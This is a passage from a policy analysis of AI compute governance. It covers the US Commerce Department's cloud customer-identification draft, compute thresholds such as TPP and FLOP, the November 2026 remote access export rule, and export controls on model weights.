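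The estimates for a single company are more useful:

| Task | Cost per company |
|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $1,806, once |
| Writing an identification programme | $9,440, once |
| Checking 100 to 1,000 new accounts | $3,894 to $38,940 a year |
| Updating the programme | $4,872 to $39,624 a year |
| Certifying it to Commerce | $1,729 to $3,617 a year |

These recurring costs total about $10,500 to $82,000 a year. Companies with foreign resellers would pay somewhat more. Commerce assumed that each customer check would take an operations manager 20 minutes and cost $39.

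Smaller providers thought Commerce's cost estimate was far too low. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, includes one member's estimate that setting up an identification programme could take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million. The member had an obvious interest in a high number, but Commerce's tables include only the time of managers and lawyers, and omit engineers, identity-checking software and secure storage. Engineers would have to add identity checks because most sign-up pages can take a credit card but cannot check a passport.

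A neocloud with 200 customers would have to charge each of them an extra $5,000 to recover $1 million. A team renting eight chips for a month would notice the extra charge, but it would hardly matter to a developer leasing thousands.

i2Coalition also pointed to a survey in which banks put the cost of a single customer review at $500 to $4,500. Bank reviews are probably more thorough than anything the draft required, so this comparison is less persuasive than the missing engineers.

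The Commerce Department could not quantify the proposal's benefits. It correctly argued that cyberattacks are expensive and increasingly common, but this does not show how many attacks the identity checks would prevent.

### What the commenters said

Commerce received 522 comments, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), an article by the law firm Akin. Commenters were more supportive in the 2021 consultation, when many backed broad record keeping and generally favoured verifying the identity of all prospective customers.

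One common complaint in 2024 was that a rule about foreigners would require checks on Americans. A provider cannot tell that a customer is foreign without checking, so i2Coalition expected providers to demand identity documents from everyone. The draft gives this reading some support, because the Department of Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would have to collect minimum data on all prospective customers, though they would not have to verify Americans in the same way as foreigners. The trade groups also argued that IEEPA gives the president no power over purely domestic transactions.

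The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' passports to prove to auditors that they had checked, and it asked Commerce to require that the copies be promptly destroyed. It noted that a driving licence does not prove that someone is a US person, since foreign visitors can get one. (The draft also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so proof of where a founder lives might be enough.) CDT also thought that keeping foreigners' payment details and access logs for two years would attract hackers.

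CDT had a more serious legal objection to the training reports. The Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before making a cloud provider hand over customer records. Under the draft, providers would send Commerce names, payment details and access logs without any of these. CDT relied partly on an article by Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, and Richard Salgado, who had worked on law enforcement matters at Google. This objection is harder to answer than the complaints about cost, because Commerce cannot use a regulation to override a statute. CDT did not think the record-keeping duties had this problem.

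Providers also doubted that they could carry out the reporting duty. i2Coalition argued that they cannot monitor what customers run and lack the staff to judge whether a model meets a technical definition. It wanted providers to be allowed to rely on the customer's word. The argument is convincing for a web host with thousands of small accounts, but less so for a neocloud that has spent weeks negotiating a lease for a large cluster. Heim and colleagues thought that a provider could probably recognise a large training run from its pattern of use. Relying on the customer's word would also defeat much of the purpose of making providers report.

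The larger companies concentrated on whether the checks would stop anyone. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade group whose members include major cloud providers, argued that hackers would use stolen identities or disguise their location. Both trade groups cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. This was a judgement, as the committee had not seen any rigorous studies. It also may not apply to large-scale AI training, because someone with a stolen credit card can rent a server for a weekend but would struggle to lease thousands of chips for three months.

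Amazon's cloud division warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The Warsaw startup shows how easily that could happen. Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and target the checks more narrowly (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft had itself proposed know-your-customer checks for advanced AI in 2023, but this draft would also cover a foreign student with a free trial.

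Several commenters preferred the exemption to the rule. CCIA wanted programmes for deterring abuse to become the main approach, but complained that Commerce could revoke an exemption without notice or an appeal. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked for similar changes in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024). It wanted Commerce to list what a programme must contain, give providers time to build one, and follow due process before revoking an exemption. A neocloud is unlikely to spend a year building a programme if Commerce can revoke its exemption without notice.

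### California's narrower version

California's legislature passed a much narrower duty in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Operators would have had to act only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which was limited to extremely expensive models.

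The operator would then have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat this before each further use on that scale. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

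SB 1047 was tougher than the federal draft in some ways. Unlike the federal draft, it would have required providers to ask about a customer's purpose when the customer opened an account, and to build a way of shutting down a training run. But it treated foreign and American customers alike, and most small developers would never have used enough computing power to come under it. The startups in Warsaw and San Francisco would have faced the same checks, and only if they trained at that scale. For a rule concerned with dangerous models, computing power is a more sensible dividing line than nationality, though it would do little against hackers.

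Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the duty on clusters. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted a year later, has no such duty.

### What remains of the federal proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The training reports relied on that order, so Commerce would probably need a new order or a statute before it could require them. The duty to supervise foreign resellers also came from Order 14110, but part of it might survive because the 2021 order covers foreign "sub-lessees" of American cloud services as well as direct customers.

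The rest of the draft relies on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed and did not revoke when he revoked Biden's order. Commerce could still use it to require identity checks, records and annual certifications, and to impose special measures. These provisions have the least to do with AI. The Warsaw startup would still have to identify its founders to its provider, which would no longer have to report the startup's training run.

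Akin expected a final rule when the comment period closed in April 2024, but AGORA's listing shows that Commerce had not issued one two years later. It is unclear whether Commerce still plans to. Commerce expected to give providers up to a year to comply, so even a final rule issued since May 2026 would probably not bind them yet. Its section numbers would also differ from the proposal's, because in July 2024 Commerce's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the regulations that the proposal would have amended to another part of the federal code.

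## How much computing power brings a developer within a rule

The 2024 draft did not say how large a training run had to be before a provider had to report it. Other rules set thresholds of two kinds. Some count the total operations used to train a model, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion Rule both set this threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Others measure capacity, which is the maximum speed of a group of chips. The order also set a capacity threshold of 10^20 operations a second, and the remote access rule of November 2026 uses 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

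Only the last of these numbers is still in force, but California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 FLOP and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25, so both kinds of threshold still matter to developers.

A provider can check capacity more easily than total operations, because it can count the chips on the day it signs the lease. The total number of operations depends on how long the customer keeps the chips and how efficiently its software uses them. But a capacity limit, read literally, treats 800 chips rented for an afternoon the same as 800 chips rented for a year.

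### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define TPP for a single chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count that as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

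Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion "dense" 16-bit operations a second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.) The 989 already includes the factor of 2, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives about 760 chips.

Newer hardware reaches the limit with far fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips that together perform about 180,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, or 2,880,000 TPP, so a fifth rack exceeds the limit. The next version, the GB300, is no faster at 16 bits but much faster at 4 bits, which is mainly useful for running finished models. Its highest TPP is 4,320,000, based on about 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so a third rack exceeds the limit. A developer that trains at 16 bits would get no extra speed from the GB300 but would reach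 the limit with a third fewer chips.

The order's cluster test set a threshold of 10^20 operations a second but did not specify a bit length. About 100,000 H100s would reach it at 16 bits, but half as many could at 8 bits. TPP largely removes this ambiguity.

A capacity test also has to define which chips are counted together. The executive order counted machines joined by very fast networks in a single data center. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) similarly excluded computers connected over long distances through the internet from "supercomputers". The remote access rule goes further by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer with 400 H100s in each of two linked sites could therefore exceed the limit.

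It is less clear whether different customers' chips count together toward the limit. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute for "companies" based in the listed countries, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to companies combined, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each could put a data center over it.

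### From 760 chips to 10^26 operations

A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. A developer with 760 H100s would need ten and a half years to complete it. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,500 chips.

Rental prices vary with the length of the contract and the quality of the network. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour, the whole run would cost about $176 million, and renting 760 chips for 90 days would cost about $4.1 million. Each extra dollar on the hourly price would add $70 million to the cost of the whole run. Some small developers could still afford $176 million, which is about five weeks of the rent that Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX.

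BIS has used quite different figures for what counts as a lot of computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders let a recipient get up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Wiley's 2025 alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* described the exception as covering amounts that do not present significant national security risks. The remote access rule calls less than half that amount "significant". The two rules cover different customers, though. Companies based in arms-embargoed countries, which BIS trusts much less, could never use the exception. The lower number therefore reflects who the customer is at least as much as what the chips can do.

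### Three developers against the thresholds

Suppose three developers rent 500, 3,000 and 40,000 H100s, and each trains one model for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The largest developer would pay about $73 million a month at the assumed price, roughly half of Reflection's rent.

| Threshold | 500 chips | 3,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule: 12,000,000 TPP (in force) | Under: 7.9 million | Over: 47 million | Over: 633 million |
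| EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP (in force) | Under: 1.5 × 10^24 | Just under: 9.2 × 10^24 | Over: 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 FLOP: SB 53 (in force), Executive Order 14110 (revoked), AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Under | Under | Over |
| Order's cluster test: 10^20 operations a second (revoked) | Under: 4.9 × 10^17 | Under: 3.0 × 10^18 | Under: 4.0 × 10^19 |
| AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception: 26,900,000 TPP a year (rescinded) | Within it | Too large | Too large |

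The developer with 3,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold if it trained for eight more days. The one with 40,000 would pass 10^26 FLOP after 73 days without owning or renting a cluster big enough to meet the order's other test. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order treated a foreign customer's model as reportable only if it met both tests. A foreign customer with 40,000 chips could therefore have trained one of the largest models in the world without a report, by using a smaller cluster for longer.

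Whether a rule applies can depend on who owns the developer and where the chips are, as well as how many chips it uses. The remote access rule would not apply if a San Francisco startup with American owners rented all 40,000 chips, but it would apply to the provider of a Chinese-owned startup using 3,000 chips in a Malaysian data center. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, so the Chinese-owned startup might avoid the rule by using chips in Texas.

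Whether a rule applies can also depend on what the computing power is used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A Chinese retailer could presumably rent thousands of chips for such a system, but would have to use them only for that.

Developers that buy chips face a much lower threshold. The EAR generally treat a data-center chip as advanced at 4,800 TPP, and one H100 has more than three times that, so even the developer with 500 chips may need a licence for each order if it is in a listed country. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended such licensing worldwide. The American chip trade group SIA (2025) complained that the rule's controls applied regardless of use or cluster size. The complaint had most force for small buyers, though the exception for small orders would have helped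 many of them.

The AI Diffusion Rule also set caps for whole countries. Many countries could have installed at most 790 million TPP of advanced chips from 2025 through 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. The largest of the three developers would have used 80 percent of such a country's allocation. A country cap can therefore exclude a small developer because larger developers in the same country have used up the allocation.

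### What the thresholds miss

A limit on training compute works as a safety measure only if dangerous models generally take more compute than harmless ones. One reason to expect this is that developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more compute. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Training used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text. That is a third of the EU's threshold and 3 percent of California's. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

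The remote access rule's limit would do better here, because 2,048 such chips have about 32 million TPP. Even so, 750 H100s, just under the limit, could supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months. (DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, so the whole project took more computing power than this.)

The largest models don't always use the most training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which was released some months earlier. GPT-5 performed better on most tests.

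Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek reported that this stage and the related work for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 needed. V3 scored 39 percent on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, and R1 scored 80 percent. A 5 percent increase in compute would make little difference under any threshold. Reinforcement learning can also be harder for a provider to recognise, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which looks like inference.

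Some laws try to count the computing power used after a model's initial training. SB 53 includes what a developer uses for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning on an earlier model. Counting it helps when a developer uses a lot of computing power for this work, as some now do, but not when a small amount changes the model greatly.

Distillation is a harder problem because a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of computing power that someone else paid for. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $17 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics.

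That figure can be misleading, since Alibaba had already spent millions of chip-hours on the underlying model, and good mathematics scores do not make a model dangerous. Still, no compute threshold could usefully cover a job of seven chip-hours, because it would also cover thousands of students. The same difficulty arises when someone removes a model's safeguards. Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study the risks of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, but its threshold of 10^26 operations would rarely have covered either activity.

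A developer can also improve results by using more computing power when it runs the model. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, software made the model keep working when it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50 to 57 percent without further training. A threshold for training compute does not count this extra computing, but a capacity threshold covers it. BIS mentioned both training and running advanced models when it explained the remote access rule. The 12,000,000 TPP limit is therefore more relevant than a training threshold for a developer that trains little but runs many copies of a model.

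A developer can also stay under some thresholds by splitting a run among providers, but it can benefit from any of these methods without doing so.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler (2024) reply to this kind of objection in *Training Compute Thresholds*, saying that a threshold should only pick out models for closer inspection, and that regulators should decide what to require after looking at what a model can do. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and outsiders can check it fairly cheaply.

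Heim and colleagues similarly argue that a frontier-scale threshold lets a cloud provider concentrate on a few large customers and leave the rest alone. They also acknowledge that researchers still need to find other measurable signs of dangerous development.

This reply works for large but harmless models, since a regulator can inspect one and take no further action, but it works less well for small but dangerous models, which nobody inspects. The executive order partly addressed this with a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The developer with 500 chips would cross that threshold in six days. Setting a lower threshold for a specific danger makes more sense than lowering the general one, which would cover many developers whose models don't need inspecting.

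The choice of limit also depends on what happens to a developer that exceeds it. A rough limit is acceptable if it only triggers a short report, which takes little work. Under the remote access rule, exceeding the limit means that someone must get a licence, and a startup could lose its place in a data center while BIS considers the application. A limit that triggers a licence requirement therefore needs a better justification than one that triggers a report.

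Regulators could revise the threshold regularly, as Egan and Heim wanted, but that also has a drawback. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule that leading developers were increasing their computing power severalfold each year. If regulators raise the threshold to keep pace, they exempt models that would have counted among the most capable a year or two earlier, even though those models are no less dangerous than before.

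## Export licences for chips and for renting them out remotely

Before November 2026, a company in Shanghai could not buy H100s without a US licence, but it could rent thousands of them in Malaysia because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out computing power as exporting. The remote access rule changed this for large rentals to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, so providers now have to find out which of their customers are based in those places.

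### Why renting was not exporting

In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS said that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover remote computing because the chips did not move. It took the same view of software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

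This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI training. A developer needs the chips only until the training run ends, and it keeps the weights afterwards. A Chinese developer that rents 3,000 H100s in Malaysia for three months gets the same model it would have got by buying them.

Reversing its opinions would have been legally risky for BIS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and remote access from Shanghai is hard to describe as any of these. BIS has instead attached conditions to the chips.

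### Earlier limits on remote use

The first of these conditions came on 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes BIS's other announcements that day, including a warning that using certain Huawei chips could break US export law. Under BIS guidance on training AI models, also issued that day, an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a company based in an arms-embargoed country. The same applied if a cloud company used chips it already had in this way.

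The guidance covered very few rentals. A Chinese startup training a general-purpose chatbot was unaffected, and a provider rarely knows that a customer's model is meant for military intelligence. The guidance also interpreted existing controls without adding new ones.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 added a condition that recipients screen their remote users. As an example of an unauthorized user, the Federal Register notice gives a party already barred under part 744 of the EAR, which contains many of the restrictions on particular users and uses. A Shenzhen startup that rents H200s from a Chinese cloud company could therefore face an identity check because of an American licence, though it should pass if it is not barred. BIS would find it hard to tell whether a cloud company in China was doing these checks properly.

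In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS repeated that sales of advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). BIS also assured genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop activities that complied with the EAR, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). So in the summer of 2026, a Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive one H100 but could still rent thousands from a nearby data center.

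### How the remote access rule works

The new control is in section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppose a neocloud in Norway has ordered 2,000 H100s. Sending chips to Norway doesn't normally require a licence, but the exporter now needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center providing significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau ("restricted customers"). The arms-embargoed countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

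As in the 2024 draft on customer identification, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule considers what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. If the Norwegian neocloud has announced a large contract with a developer in Beijing, the exporter can't ignore the announcement and ship the chips.

The limit for "significant" compute is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. It applies across linked data centers, so Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. The control also covers indirect access. If the neocloud rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Dubai, which rents them to the Beijing developer, the neocloud's chips are still serving a restricted customer.

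Now suppose the neocloud had no restricted customers when the chips arrived but signs one a year later. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move, and the Bureau of Industry and Security relies on this to require a new licence. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, has to get the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, so a firm that bought the data center second-hand would be covered.

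The rule also withholds an exemption that helps many foreign manufacturers. The EAR generally don't apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. This rule applies however small that share is, so a foreign company can't avoid it by building American chips into its own servers.

Providers that were already renting significant compute to restricted customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, if they want to continue. A provider that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. The penalty BIS mentions is "future export restrictions", which could block the provider's next order of chips. BIS may have chosen this penalty because its power over an existing rental, with no new shipment or change of use, is less certain.

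Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. If BIS considers an earlier project unlawful, a provider applying for a licence could be describing its own violation.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the provider normally can't see the customer's code. The exemption doesn't help a small developer training a general model.

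BIS reviews licence applications from providers that rent out chips remotely case by case, which is more lenient than its approach to selling the fastest chips to China. Exporters to China still face a presumption of denial for chips too powerful for the January 2026 policy, but if a Chinese developer rented the same chips in Norway, BIS would consider the provider's application on its merits.

The rule preserves some of the earlier freedom to rent out chips. Wiley's lawyers read it as materially narrowing BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. A provider can still rent 500 H100s to a restricted customer if that customer's use stays under the limit when added to any other use that counts. The rule also does not cover chips that never leave the United States.

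### Licences for chips going to five more countries

The November rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no restricted customer will use them. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including China and many countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and BIS has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

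Exporters must file monthly reports to use the exemption for American companies, and the first reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed. A small developer in Singapore that wanted to buy its own cluster would need a licence, even if it had no connection with China.

The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. Microsoft would still need to watch who rented its Malaysian chips, because the remote access rule applies to American companies' foreign data centers too.

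### A Chinese-founded startup in Singapore

Suppose a startup founded in Hangzhou in 2023 has since moved its headquarters to Singapore, as the AI agent company Manus did in 2025. In December 2026, it asks a Malaysian neocloud for 1,500 H100s to train a model over 90 days. Those chips total about 24 million TPP, twice the remote access limit.

If the neocloud has to order the chips, the exporter needs a licence because they are going to Malaysia, regardless of who the startup is. If the neocloud already has them, it has to decide whether the startup is a restricted customer. BIS requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In practice, the neocloud would need to ask at least these questions:

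- Where is the startup's official headquarters, and where do the people who run it work?
- Which company is at the top of the ownership chain, and where is that company based?
- Does anyone in a restricted country own shares, appoint directors or control votes?
- Will another company use the chips, or receive the finished model under a contract?

The startup's answer to the first question may be perfectly honest and still not settle the matter. The result depends on the details:

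| What the neocloud finds | Does the rental need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Singapore company is at the top and its managers work there, but the founders are Chinese citizens | Probably not, since the test concerns where the company is based |
| The original Hangzhou company still owns most of the startup | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| A Cayman Islands company is at the top, and its executives work in Hangzhou | Unclear; BIS could treat Hangzhou as the real headquarters |
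| The startup is fully Singaporean, but its Hangzhou subsidiary will run the training | Probably, because the subsidiary is itself a company based in China |
| A Chinese investment fund owns 30 percent | Probably not, unless the fund controls the company, but the neocloud has to check |

The Cayman Islands example is realistic, because many Chinese startups use a holding company there to raise money from foreign investors. The neocloud could see every share certificate and still not know how BIS would classify the startup. The 30 percent example is difficult because BIS gives no ownership percentage in its summary of the November rule, whereas the 2024 draft on customer identification counted anyone who owned a quarter of a company.

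The neocloud should also ask whether any shareholder is on a US restricted list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a separate rule extending restrictions on certain listed companies to businesses they own at least half of. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. A 90-day run that started in December 2026 would still be going when the suspension ended, so the neocloud could sign a lawful contract and need a licence to continue a few weeks later.

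If the answers remain unclear, the neocloud can ask for more documents or seek advice from BIS. In its general guidance, BIS advises exporters to resolve any warning signs before going ahead, and otherwise to hold the transaction or consult the agency. The neocloud could also apply for a licence as a precaution, but the startup would have to wait for the decision while another customer offered to take the chips.

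Alternatively, the neocloud could rent the startup fewer chips. A rental of 700 H100s would be under the limit, provided the neocloud had no other restricted customers whose use might count towards it. The same training run would then take about 193 days instead of 90. That delay may hurt a startup trying to release a model before its competitors almost as much as a refusal would.

The neocloud's easiest choice is to refuse, which would leave the startup with no licence decision to challenge. The startup could try an American provider in Malaysia, but that provider would have to ask the same questions. It could also rent chips in Texas, where the remote access rule would not apply.

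### Objections to the November rule

Chinese companies can rent chips in Texas without a licence, which is a serious problem for the rule. BIS justifies the control by citing what these companies could do with the models they train, including developing weapons and conducting cyber-espionage. Those dangers are the same wherever the chips are. A defender of the rule could reply that American authorities can inspect and shut down a data center in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia. That would help if they discovered something dangerous in time, but no licence requirement prompts them to look.

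Another objection is that a company's headquarters is a poor guide to what it is training. The rule can affect a Shanghai startup building a translation model but not a Singaporean one building a hacking tool. But a provider can usually find out where a company is based, whereas it can't reliably find out what a model is for. American officials also worry that the Chinese government could compel a company to hand over its model, whatever the company's intentions. These are reasonable grounds for treating Chinese developers differently, but a rule based on them restricts China and only very indirectly controls dangerous AI.

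The burden falls heavily on providers in Southeast Asia. In August 2026, before BIS issued the rule, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted that restrictions on remote access would increase compliance work for cloud companies and data center operators there. The final rule went further by requiring licences for the region's chips while exempting American companies. Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomes this as an advantage for American firms. For a small developer in Jakarta, it could mean fewer local providers and more dependence on the hyperscalers.

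BIS defends this on the grounds that chips do go missing in these countries. For example, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. BIS can also punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. These reasons support closer checks on local providers, but a Malaysian neocloud with a clean record might reasonably object that it can't file the same monthly reports as Microsoft.

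The January and November rules together also fit poorly with Egan and Heim's argument that renting chips to Chinese companies is safer than selling to them. BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China, then made it harder to rent them out elsewhere. A supporter of the rules might answer that sales and rentals now both go through licensing, so the government at least sees the large transactions.

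The way the government wrote the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS staff will have to interpret wording that others chose, such as what counts as a linked data center.

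BIS also put the rule into force without asking for comments first. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 Act to do this. Advance notice might have let Chinese companies rush to sign leases and providers rush to order chips. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027, but a correction the following summer would come too late for a startup that loses its provider in December.

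China may retaliate as well. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill is meant to settle the legal question by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 Act. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, without having to tie the requirement to a shipment or a change of use.

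Senators introduced a companion bill, S. 3519. The Senate appears not to have passed either bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The best argument for the Act is that BIS's current authority is uncertain where the rule goes furthest. When a Malaysian data center signs a Chinese customer, BIS has to argue that the data center has "transferred" chips that are still in the same racks. BIS can't easily argue this if the customer was there before the rule. A company that disagreed would have trouble suing, because Congress exempted export rules from most of the usual grounds for challenging regulations in court. It might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it, and few small providers would want to risk a penalty.

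The Act could also apply to chips in the United States. It defines remote access by whether the user is somewhere other than where the machine is, so BIS could use it to cover a Chinese company logging in to a data center in Texas.

Supporters also hope that a statute would last longer than a regulation, because BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May. This argument is weaker, since the Act would give BIS a power without requiring BIS to use it, and a later administration could drop the licence requirement without repealing the statute. The Act by itself also would not settle how a neocloud should treat a Cayman Islands company with executives in Hangzhou. BIS would still have to define a headquarters and set the amount of computing power at which the location of a customer's headquarters matters.

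## Export licences for model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls from chips to AI models, requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced ones abroad. BIS never enforced this requirement and deleted it in November 2026. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used other powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models for more than two weeks. A developer can therefore still face export controls on a model, but no published rule sets out when they apply.

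### How weights can be an export

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry across the Atlantic in half an hour. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover information as well as goods, so sending a controlled file from Virginia to Warsaw can be an export, just as shipping a server can. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

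Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the AI Diffusion Rule that sending advanced models abroad increased the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient was an approved company in an allied country. It cited intelligence and homeland security assessments that such models could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance and help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Chip controls alone would not deal with these risks, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one.

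BIS therefore created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies would have been exempt if they stored the weights securely outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS planned to consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security in reviewing applications.

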